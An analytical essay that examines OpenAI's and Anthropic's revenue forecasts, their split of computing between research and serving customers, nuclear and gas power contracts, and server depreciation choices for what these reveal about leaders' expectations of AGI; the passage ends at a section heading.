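OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 doubled in about a year and a half, from $174 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*) to $350 billion. In between, it rose to $200 billion (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*) and then to more than $280 billion (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The $350 billion figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, so OpenAI had a reason to appear able to pay.

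Anthropic's forecasts rose faster. In November 2025 it raised its earlier numbers by up to 28% (Drecksler, 2025, *Anthropic projects $70B in revenue by 2028 and more free cash flow*). The Information then reported that Anthropic had raised its 2026 forecast by another 20% and expected to turn cash-positive a year later than previously projected. By August, Anthropic had nearly tripled its forecast for 2028.

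Between April and September 2025, OpenAI raised its expected revenue through 2030 by about $67 billion, but its expected cash flow over the same years fell by about $85 billion, so its planned spending rose by roughly $150 billion. The extra spending makes sense if it pays off after 2030 or in some way that OpenAI left out of the projection, as a leader who expected AGI might well believe. It also makes sense if rivals had made it more expensive to keep up.

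### Inside one OpenAI projection

The September 2025 version is the most useful to analyze because The Information obtained its breakdown of revenue by product. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Developer access (the API) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Agents | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
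| New products and free users | — | 2 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 13 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 145 | 200 |
| Growth over the year before | | 131% | 100% | 67% | 45% | 38% |

Projected growth slows every year, as growth does at most successful companies. The slowdown is most striking for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because they are the product closest to AGI. OpenAI expected to sell $25 billion worth in 2029 and the same in 2030. It was reportedly considering prices of $2,000 to $20,000 a month for each agent, so $25 billion a year would pay for roughly 100,000 to a million of them. If OpenAI had expected an automated researcher in 2028 to lead quickly to AI that could do most office work, it should have expected agent sales to grow rapidly.

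The line for unnamed new products could include revenue from AGI, but not much. It totals $127 billion from 2026 through 2030, and OpenAI expected about $110 billion of that to come from free users, through advertising or shopping commissions. That leaves about $17 billion for everything else.

The ChatGPT line would take about 375 million people paying $20 a month. OpenAI passed 100 million paying users in December 2026.

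Later versions relied even more on advertising. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads that year and $100 billion in 2030, assuming 2.75 billion people would use its products every week. The 2030 figure is about $36 per user. Live in the Future's *Anthropic Is Projecting $200 Billion in 2028 Revenue* (2026) puts the whole advertising market at about $1 trillion, so OpenAI's 2030 projection equals about a tenth of it.

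The newer total of $350 billion would give OpenAI about as much revenue as Microsoft has now. Reaching it from $36 billion would take growth of 77% a year for four years. Yet $350 billion is 0.7% of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays in wages each year.

### Could AGI fit in these numbers?

Projected revenue equal to a small share of wages doesn't rule out AGI, because competition could make AI labor very cheap. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, based on all the work AI models could do. If AI did a tenth of that work at a tenth of the price, AI companies together would take in $300 billion. OpenAI's projected revenue by product is therefore better evidence than its total, and it fits a very successful software and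 advertising company.

Anthropic's projections are harder to classify. In November 2025 it expected over 80% of its 2028 revenue to come from developer access and related business products, The Decoder reported. Customers mostly pay for these by usage, so Anthropic could sell AGI the same way without adding a new revenue category to its forecast.

The August forecast of $190–200 billion also fits Amodei's slow case, in which the "country of geniuses" exists in 2028 but doesn't bring in trillions of dollars until 2030. Because the forecast stops in 2028, it can't be used to tell that case from one in which AGI is decades away.

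*Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a leaked forecast by analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs that Anthropic's revenue will reach $685 billion in 2030. Goldman has not published the forecast. Reaching that figure from Anthropic's own projection for 2028 would require growth of about 87% a year. Added to OpenAI's $350 billion, it comes to just over $1 trillion, the bottom of the range Amodei calls plausible for the industry. However, Goldman was helping to sell Anthropic's shares, and the research firm New Constructs valued the company at as little as $144 billion.

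Anthropic's prospectus makes bolder claims in its text than in its figures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's central business plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it fails. Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe itself this way, since the plan helps justify its research spending.

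### Forecasts against results

Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $33 billion over nine months. That is almost twice its highest forecast for the whole year. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion. The third-quarter pace, $68 billion a year, was above Anthropic's forecast for 2027 and close to the one it had made a year earlier for 2028.

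Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion over the nine months (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on*), although the company had not expected a cash-positive year until 2028. The positive cash flow may not last, because payments on its computing contracts will rise steeply. Goldman's analysts don't expect positive free cash flow until 2030. Growth has also slowed, from more than 100% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

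OpenAI's revenue forecasts were much more accurate. It publishes no accounts, but press reports allow an estimate of its 2026 revenue. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which makes OpenAI's about $10 billion. That was nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. If first-quarter revenue was at least $5 billion, in line with OpenAI's pace at the end of 2025, and fourth-quarter revenue is $12.5 billion, the total for 2026 will be about $34 billion. OpenAI had forecast 2026 revenue of $29 billion in early 2025, $30 billion that September and $36 billion in July 2026.

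OpenAI did badly miss a more recent target. In October, it reportedly expected annualized revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of 2026. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations. The reports are consistent, since steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have brought OpenAI to about $63 billion by the end of November.

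Annualized revenue is a loose measure, usually calculated by multiplying a company's revenue for a recent month or quarter to cover a year. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates its figure, but Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company adds subscription revenue to a projection of how much customers will use its products. Because the figure is based partly on a projection, it can miss a change in demand at first.

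The stall makes the 2027 forecast look optimistic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) calls the $105 billion unverified. If OpenAI started 2027 with annualized revenue of $50 billion and grew at a steady rate, it would have to reach about $190 billion by December to earn that much over the year. Advertising is bringing in $3 billion a year, and OpenAI had expected $11 billion from it in 2027.

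OpenAI's forecasts have been least accurate about cash. In early 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026, and by that September it expected to burn $17 billion. It now expects to burn $45 billion, about 80% more than in a forecast it made after September, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its operating loss in one recent quarter was $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $567 million, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

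### Surprise or understatement

Anthropic's leaders may have forecast too little revenue because they didn't expect such fast progress, or they may have told investors less than they believed. The price they sold shares at is strong evidence that they were surprised. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $170–180 billion, selling about 7% of the company. At the November 2026 valuation, 7% was worth roughly $100 billion, before allowing for shares issued in between. Founders who expected such fast progress would have had good reason to show investors a higher forecast and ask for a better price, or to sell fewer shares.

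Anthropic's shortage of computing also suggests that demand surprised the company. This is weaker evidence, because a company that deliberately orders less computing than its median forecast calls for will often run short.

Amodei's public statements were close to the forecast investors saw, which had Anthropic making $18 billion in revenue in 2026. At a steady growth rate, that would require annualized revenue to rise from $9 billion to about $32 billion over the year. If the $20–50 billion range he gave in December 2025 was for annualized revenue, $32 billion is near the middle of it.

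There is more reason to suspect understatement at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported on a podcast interview in which the investor Brad Gerstner suggested that OpenAI's revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, and Altman replied, "How about '27?" Two months earlier, OpenAI had projected only $60 billion for 2027. In the same interview, Nadella said that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it. Altman may have believed the higher number and given investors a safer one, but he may also have been boasting, and one remark is not enough evidence to tell.

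OpenAI raised its revenue forecast four times in a row, but that doesn't settle whether it was understating its forecasts. If a forecaster uses all the available information, each revision should be about as likely to go down as up, so four straight increases would happen by chance about 6% of the time. But a boom that surprised everyone could also produce four increases without any understatement.

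A company can be right about how capable its models will become and still misjudge how many people will pay for them, so even a genuine surprise about revenue may not be a surprise about AI. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the quarter when customers welcomed GPT-6, then stalled around the release of GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. Altman called the new models very smart but admitted that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make them easier to use.

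Amodei's main reason for caution was that customers would be slow to adopt new AI, but Anthropic's revenue grew faster than it had forecast. If he now expects faster adoption, he should order more computing even if his date for AGI hasn't changed. Anthropic took on many of its obligations in the summer and early fall of 2026, soon after its revenue passed its forecasts, and a changed view of its customers could account for much of that increase.

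## What the split between training and inference shows

A revenue forecast covers what a company expects to sell, but AI developers use much of their computing for things they can't sell yet. Inference for paying customers serves existing demand, while research compute, which goes to experiments and training new models, brings in no revenue until a better model comes out. A developer that uses most of its computing for research is counting on better models, so a research-heavy split looks like a sign that its leaders expect AGI.

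Spending on research is weaker evidence that a company expects transformative AI if the research pays off quickly. If a new model earns back its cost within a year through ordinary sales, a company leader with no opinion about AGI would pay for it too.

### How OpenAI used its computing

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's split for 2024 from reports on documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which put the full research cost for 2024 at $2 billion. Research and training together then came to $5 billion, or 74% of the total. Other assumptions would change that share only slightly, to 69% if the $1 billion were the whole cost or 77% if OpenAI had spread it over three years. The estimate also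 leaves out the inference Microsoft ran for its own products with OpenAI's models, which is a larger gap.

Epoch AI also estimated what OpenAI spent on final training runs, meaning the runs that produced the models it released. For GPT-4.5, the largest, Epoch AI put the cluster at 40,000–100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the run at 90–165 days and the rent at $1.50–3 per chip per hour. The (geometric) midpoints of those ranges give:

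63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for two much smaller Chinese developers that had just published prospectuses. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A small share for final runs therefore seems to be normal in model development, and is weak evidence of how ambitious a company is.

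Rivals can also benefit from a company's spending on exploration by copying what worked and skipping what didn't. Denain and Wu point to Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. A leading company that still pays for exploration must expect either to profit before rivals copy its work or to gain an advantage that copying can't take away. AGI might be such an advantage, but a year's lead in selling programming software would also justify the spending.

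OpenAI expected its spending on research computing to grow to about $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's. Scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time, and Epoch AI thinks pressure from competitors led OpenAI to release GPT-5 sooner.

No equally detailed estimate exists for later years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That puts the 2025 total at about $17 billion, with research just over half of it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes leaked 2025 accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. This is consistent with a computing total of about $17 billion, though some of the money may not have been for computing.

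### Anthropic's research bill

Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, against $2.4 billion in cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers. The $9.7 billion can't all be computing, because Anthropic's entire bill for computing and infrastructure in those six months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A chart in R&D World gives $9.74 billion as Anthropic's whole research and development budget, which presumably includes researchers' pay.

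If all of the $2.4 billion was computing, serving customers took 27% of the computing bill, and the other $6.5 billion went to everything else. This agrees with *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), which puts the customers' share at less than a third. That split would also leave about $3.2 billion of the research budget for other costs, mainly people. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives personnel costs of $1.9 billion for the second quarter alone, so the figures are at least compatible.

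Kahn's report that cost of revenue had risen 135% in a year makes it possible to estimate the earlier split as well.

| Company and period | All computing | Serving customers | Everything else, mostly research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion (26%) | $5 billion (74%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 (rough) | $17 billion | $8 billion (46%) | $9 billion (54%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.0 billion (44%) | $1.3 billion (56%) |
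| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $2.4 billion (27%) | $6.5 billion (73%) |

The share of Anthropic's computing that went to research apparently rose while the company was short of computing and limiting customers' use. That rise is better evidence of what Anthropic believed than the size of the share. At the average rate, each dollar of computing for customers came with $6.80 of revenue, so moving some machines from research to customers could have raised sales considerably. Anthropic's leaders must have expected the research to be worth more than the sales they gave up.

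But it could have been worth more without AGI. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third. If better models caused half of that increase, and Anthropic kept 85% of it after serving costs, as it did on average in the first two quarters, the extra income would repay the $6.5 billion in under nine months.

Research also protects the sales Anthropic already has. Mowshowitz attributes the third quarter's slower growth partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. If customers leave when a rival's model is better, a company has to keep spending on research to retain them. Two companies competing this way could each put 70% of their computing into research even if neither expected AGI for decades.

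The source of the money has also changed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Dina estimates 58 cents for the third quarter. In early 2025, investors were paying for research that sales couldn't support, so they needed a strong belief in future models of some kind. By mid-2026, Anthropic could pay its whole computing bill from sales, as a successful software company pays for its next product.

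### The rest of the buildout

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only large developers whose splits can be estimated this way. The big cloud companies' accounts combine the servers they rent out with the ones they use for their own research and products, so an outsider can't work out the split from their capital spending.

Most of the buildout probably isn't for developing frontier models. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic take about a third of the computing that comes online in 2026, as Dylan Patel estimated, and use 54% to 73% of that share for research, their research takes roughly a fifth of the new computing. Research at Google, Meta and other companies would raise the total, but treating all of the industry's capital spending as a bet on better models still overestimates that bet several times over.

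### Chips that change jobs

The same chips can train models and serve customers, and Anthropic has software that assigns work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini. If a developer orders more chips than it needs for research or for customers, it can move the spare ones to the other use. This makes a large order less risky, and so weaker evidence that the developer is confident about either use.

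Some research computing costs a developer almost nothing extra. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours. Suppose customers need all of a company's chips for eight hours a day and a quarter of them for the other sixteen. Customers then use half of the chip-hours, and research can use the other half without displacing them. The company's accounts would show 50% of its computing going to research, even though it bought every chip to serve customers.

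Training and inference also overlap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), distinguishes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as the developer wants. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it takes up much of the computing. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. Even an outsider who could see exactly what the chips were doing might mistake a training site for one that serves customers.

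AI agents that do research cause the same confusion. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and publish what they use their computing for. They class coding agents used by staff, tests of new models and the attempts models make during reinforcement learning as internal inference. They separately mark inference for customers that later becomes training data. Idle machines have their own category, which matters at a company installing chips as fast as Anthropic is.

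Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first attempt at such figures. The company estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of its research computing and safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At the first half's rate of spending, 12% comes to about $1.6 billion a year.

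The 12% share bears more directly on timelines than the research total does. If Anthropic's leaders expected their plan to build better AI with AI to succeed soon, they should be moving computing toward it. But the figure covers a single week, so it can't show whether the share is rising. Even a rising share could mean only that agents had become good enough to be worth running, whatever leaders expected of future models.

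### Small training runs in large data centers

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and that many took far fewer (covered in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). McCandlish also clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. These figures give a reason to doubt the common view that multi-gigawatt campuses are a sign that developers plan ever larger training runs.

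Denain and Wu's method gives an idea of what a run of that size costs. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If it averages 30% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, the cost is:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $190 million

That is about 3% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. If the chips averaged only 10% of their peak speed, as they might in a run that was mostly reinforcement learning, the cost would be about $560 million, or 9% of that spending.

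The run would take 94 million chip-hours at the higher speed. A one-gigawatt site with 350,000 chips could finish it in 11 days even if its chips were no faster than H100s, and current ones are much faster. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took around 2 × 10^26 operations in 2024. Most Claude models of 2026 therefore probably needed less computing than GPT-4.5, though Anthropic's total computing bill had grown enormously since then.

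McCandlish's statement covers only most released models, so the largest could have taken more compute. Vladimir Nesov thought it was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10^26. The statement also doesn't cover unreleased models. 机器之心 points out that Kaplan charted three internal models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Anthropic's next generation may need much larger training runs.

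Still, a giant data center doesn't imply a plan for a giant training run. Small runs also don't suggest that Anthropic's leaders expect slow progress. If frontier models took less computing to train than GPT-4.5 did, much of their improvement probably came from better algorithms and data, and researchers improve both by running many experiments. A leader who expected such improvements to lead to AGI in two years would want many chips, but wouldn't need to use them all on one model.

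### What the buildings can show

A data center's layout is a clue to its purpose. In pretraining, tens of thousands of chips work on one model and must exchange results every few seconds or faster, so engineers place them close together with very fast links between them. Answering a customer's question takes only a small group of chips, so a company can do it from any of dozens of sites and may choose ones near its users. Epoch AI could estimate the size of GPT-4.5's cluster partly because the likely site, Microsoft's complex in Goodyear, Arizona, was in one place and visible from above.

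Networking equipment is the most useful detail for telling whether a site is meant for training. It costs extra to connect every chip on a campus at full speed, or to run high-capacity fiber between campuses so that they can work on one model, and a company that only wanted to answer customers' questions would have little reason to pay for it. A site with little backup power is also more likely to be for training, because a training run can stop and resume from its last saved state, while customers notice an outage at once.

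The layout of a company's sites can be stronger evidence against pretraining than for it. Many small, loosely connected sites are poor places to pretrain a large model, but a single large campus can also serve customers well, and a company might build one just because land and power were cheap there. Distance from users matters less than it used to, because someone who waits ten minutes for an agent to finish a task won't notice a delay of a tenth of a second. Sites far apart can also contribute to reinforcement learning, because they can produce the attempts and send back only the results. A tightly linked cluster such as Meta's Prometheus shows that its owner wants to be able to train large models, but not how capable the owner expects those models to be.

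## What long power contracts and asset lives show

Neither long power contracts nor the asset lives in companies' accounts are good evidence against a short timeline. Chips last a few years, but the contracts for the electricity that runs them often last 20, and companies' accounts treat servers as useful for five or six years. A company that signs up for power until 2047 may still expect transformative AI by 2030. What it pays to get that power sooner can be more informative.

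### Nuclear power now and in the 2030s

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular plant or supplier. The first table covers plants that are already running or that their owners can upgrade or restart.

| Buyer and seller | Plant | Capacity | Power starts | Length | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Constellation | Crane, formerly Three Mile Island unit 1 (restart) | 835 MW | 2027 | 20 years | Environmental review finished in September |
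| Amazon and Talen | Susquehanna | Up to 1,920 MW | Already supplying Amazon on site | 17 years | Signed in 2025, with a switch to grid delivery planned for 2026 |
| Amazon and Constellation | Calvert Cliffs (upgrade) | 190 MW | As upgrades finish | 20 years | Signed in September |
| Google and Constellation | 11 reactors (upgrades) | 890 MW | 2028 to 2032 | 20 years | Signed by October |
| Google and Constellation | Constellation's existing plants | 2,700 MW | Plants already running | 15 years | Signed by October |
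| Meta and Constellation | Clinton | About 1,100 MW | June 2027 | 20 years | Signed in 2025, plant already running |
| Meta and Vistra | Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley | 2,609 MW, including 433 MW of upgrades | Late 2026 to 2034 | 20 years | Signed by January |

The second table covers reactors that developers have yet to finish, and in most cases to start.

| Buyer and developer | Project | Capacity | Power starts | Length | Status in late 2026 |
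|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Kairos | Hermes 2, Tennessee, then others | 50 MW, then up to 500 MW by 2035 | 2030 | Not published | Kairos broke ground in April |
| Amazon and X-energy | Cascade, Washington | 320 MW, expandable to 960 MW | Not published | Not published | No application for a permit |
| Meta and TerraPower | Two reactors, with rights to energy from six more | 690 MW, plus 2,100 MW | 2032 at the earliest | Not published | Meta is funding early development |
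| Meta and Oklo | Pike County, Ohio | Up to 1,200 MW | 2030 at the earliest | Not published | Meta agreed to prepay for power |

The first group adds up to about 10 gigawatts, roughly what OpenAI's planned Ohio campus would need alone. Most of that power comes from plants that already feed the grid, so buying it does little to bring a data center online sooner. But the upgrades and restarts add electricity within a few years. At Crane, Constellation moved the restart from 2028 to 2027 after getting an earlier grid connection. Federal regulators also let the company transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

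A signed 20-year contract can still depend on approvals not yet granted. Crane's previous license ran only to April 2034, so Constellation will need an extension to supply Microsoft into the late 2040s. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the company plans to seek an extension to 2054.

The agreements for new reactors are closer to options. Amazon has the right to buy power from the first 320 megawatts at Cascade, a plant planned by the public power agency Energy Northwest. But Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) found no published price or delivery date, and X-energy told investors that the project depends on Amazon's development funding, some of which may arrive only as the project meets milestones. The reactor design is making progress, however. In November, American regulators approved construction of a plant of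 the same type for the chemical company Dow, as Sonal Patel (2026) reported in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR*.

Meta's arrangements are similar. World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* describes early funding for two TerraPower reactors and rights to energy from six more. Meta can support these projects now and leave most of the spending for the 2030s. A leader who expected AGI in 2028 could want the option to defer spending as much as one who expected it in 2045.

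### Why the contracts run so long

Long contracts help power plant owners raise money, hire workers and build up supply chains, according to Google's head of energy in Corio (2026), *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*. Vistra's contract with Meta gives it the confidence to seek another 20 years of operation for each reactor. Talen told investors in November that its Amazon contract and a new seven-year deal had fixed 40% of its gross margin through 2036 (Talen Energy, *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement*, 2026).

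Companies with no stake in AGI sign these contracts too. The American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* describes new agreements that run 15 to 20 years and start between 2029 and 2032. One buyer, Walmart, wants 176 megawatts, mainly for a distribution center in Illinois. If a retailer and an AI company both accept terms of about 20 years, the length probably reflects what the seller needs.

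A long contract also puts less money at risk than its length suggests. Microsoft is paying about $100 per megawatt-hour for power from Crane, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Data Center Project Tracker* (2026). If the plant runs 90% of the time, it will produce 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year, for which Microsoft will pay about $660 million, or $13 billion over 20 years. Microsoft expects to spend slightly more than that 20-year total on capital investment in an average month of 2026.

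If the buyer stopped needing the power, it would lose much less than $13 billion as long as it could resell the power or use it elsewhere. If the market price had fallen to $50 per megawatt-hour, the loss would be $330 million a year. Amazon's contract with Talen is larger, at $18 billion over 17 years (POWER Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*), but costs only about $1.1 billion a year.

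The contract might also become more valuable if AGI arrived, because computing would be worth more and computers need electricity. A company that had fixed its price in 2026 would then have scarce electricity at the old price. The contract would lose value if AI soon made energy very cheap, but new power plants would still take time to build, and existing ones would be valuable in the meantime. A leader who expects AGI within three years therefore has reasons to sign a 20-year contract, or to take on obligations to 2045, as Anthropic has.

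Some buyers have reasons that have little to do with AI progress. Meta's purchase of power from the Clinton plant supports its clean energy goals, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*. Oracle agreed in October to buy some of a Wisconsin plant's output. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) quotes an Oracle executive saying the company was absorbing about $300 million of rising costs to protect local customers. With voters turning against data centers, Oracle might have considered that worth paying for regardless of when it expected transformative AI.

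### Paying for an earlier start

Companies that can't wait for grid power burn gas on site, as xAI did with portable turbines at its first Colossus data center. Meta has contracts for about 400 megawatts of gas generation near its Prometheus cluster in Ohio, and the pipeline company Williams planned to finish building that capacity in the second half of 2026. Meta's nuclear purchases will support the same regional grid, so the company is buying both early and long-term power for the same operations.

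Generating power from gas on site usually costs more than buying it from the grid. Small turbines burn more fuel for each unit of electricity, and an owner with no grid connection has to buy spare machines in case one fails. Whether paying this extra cost is evidence that a company expects AGI depends on how much an earlier start would be worth to a company that didn't expect it.

Suppose a landlord can rent out a gigawatt of computing for $12.5 billion a year, the middle of Amodei's range. By Epoch AI's estimate, the site, chips and ordinary grid power cost $8.5 billion a year. Opening a year sooner therefore earns the landlord an extra $4 billion. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so the most the landlord should pay for a year of early power, on top of the grid price, is:

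$4 billion ÷ 8.76 million ≈ $457 per megawatt-hour

If gas on site costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than the grid, a year of it adds about $440 million, a ninth of what the earlier start is worth. Buying the turbines therefore makes sense for the landlord even if it ignores AGI. If the landlord had to pay the higher price for 20 years, it would still break even at about $54 extra per megawatt-hour, discounting future payments at 10% a year.

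A gas plant is therefore evidence of a short timeline only if the company pays far more than the grid price for its power. The premium would have to be something like $1,000 per megawatt-hour, or $8.8 billion for the year, before ordinary rents clearly failed to explain it. It might have to be even higher for a developer such as Anthropic, which earns several times what it pays for the computing that serves its customers.

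The extra amount a company pays to get computing capacity sooner is still better evidence than the length of its power contract, because it shows how much the company values having that capacity a year earlier. An observer can subtract what the company would earn from existing customers in that time and look for what explains the rest. The strongest evidence would come from a developer that paid heavily to open a research site sooner when it wasn't turning customers away.

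Comparing premiums for different years would also help show when a company's leader expects AGI. A leader who expects it in 2028 should pay much more to move a site's opening from 2028 to 2027 than to move another's from 2034 to 2033. One who expects steady growth should pay similar amounts for both, unless power is much scarcer in one year than the other. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because most companies don't publish what they pay for power or what they would have paid for a later date.

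### The accounting life of a server

A company spreads the cost of a server over the server's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the machine. A $100 billion purchase reduces annual profit by $16.7 billion if the useful life is six years, $20 billion if it is five and $33.3 billion if it is three.

Most of the large companies lengthened the useful lives they assume for servers in the early 2020s. Microsoft raised them from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon moved from five years to six in 2024 but returned to five for some servers and networking equipment in January 2025 because, it said, AI was speeding up the development of technology. It expected this change to reduce its 2025 operating profit by about $700 million. That same month, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to cut its 2025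 depreciation by $2.9 billion.

These changes don't necessarily reflect forecasts of AI progress, because the companies own different equipment and use it differently, and accountants base useful lives largely on how long past machines stayed in service. A chief executive's guess about 2028 wouldn't normally be enough to change those estimates. If the changes were forecasts, they would suggest that Amazon's Jassy expected faster progress than Meta's Zuckerberg, although Zuckerberg is the one who talks about superintelligence.

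Choosing the wrong useful life for servers also costs a company almost nothing. Meta paid the same cash for its servers whichever life it used, and a longer life only moves the expense into later years. That raises reported profits while spending is rising, which gives a company a reason to prefer a longer life that is unrelated to how fast AI improves.

### Whether old chips keep their value

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the large technology companies of depreciating their computing equipment over too many years. He estimated that AI chips have a useful life of two to three years and that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028.

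Part of the worry is that chips physically wear out. Meta recorded around 200 faults in chips or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At that rate, a year's faults would equal about 8% of the number of chips, though a fault can stop a training run without destroying a chip.

Competition from newer chips is probably the bigger threat. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in March 2025 that once the company's Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away," referring to the previous generation of chips. The rent for an H100, a Hopper chip, had already fallen from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to about $2.

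Companies that rent out chips reply that customers still want the old ones. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said on a panel, published by The Information as sponsored content, that Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips, from 2017 and 2020, were still earning strong returns. CoreWeave's chief executive said in late 2025 that when a contract for some H100s expired, the company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave has an obvious interest in saying so, and its rents, like the one Anthropic pays for xAI's Colossus 1, reflect a shortage.

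Burry and CoreWeave could each be right about different sites, depending on whether a site has spare power. An owner with spare power should keep running an old chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. But if the site has no spare power, the old chips are using electricity that new ones could use.

New computers for a one-gigawatt site cost about $5.8 billion a year, using Epoch AI's figures. If they would rent for $12.5 billion a year and the site has no spare power, the owner should replace the old computers once their rent falls below $6.7 billion, ignoring resale value. That takes just over two years if rents on old chips fall 25% a year, the rate at which Wachter and Wachter assume equipment loses value. An owner with spare power can keep the old computers until their rent no longer covers the $0.9 billion a year of running costs, which takes about nine years at the same rate.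 If rents fall only 10% a year, even an owner short of power should keep its chips for almost six years.

### What a six-year life assumes

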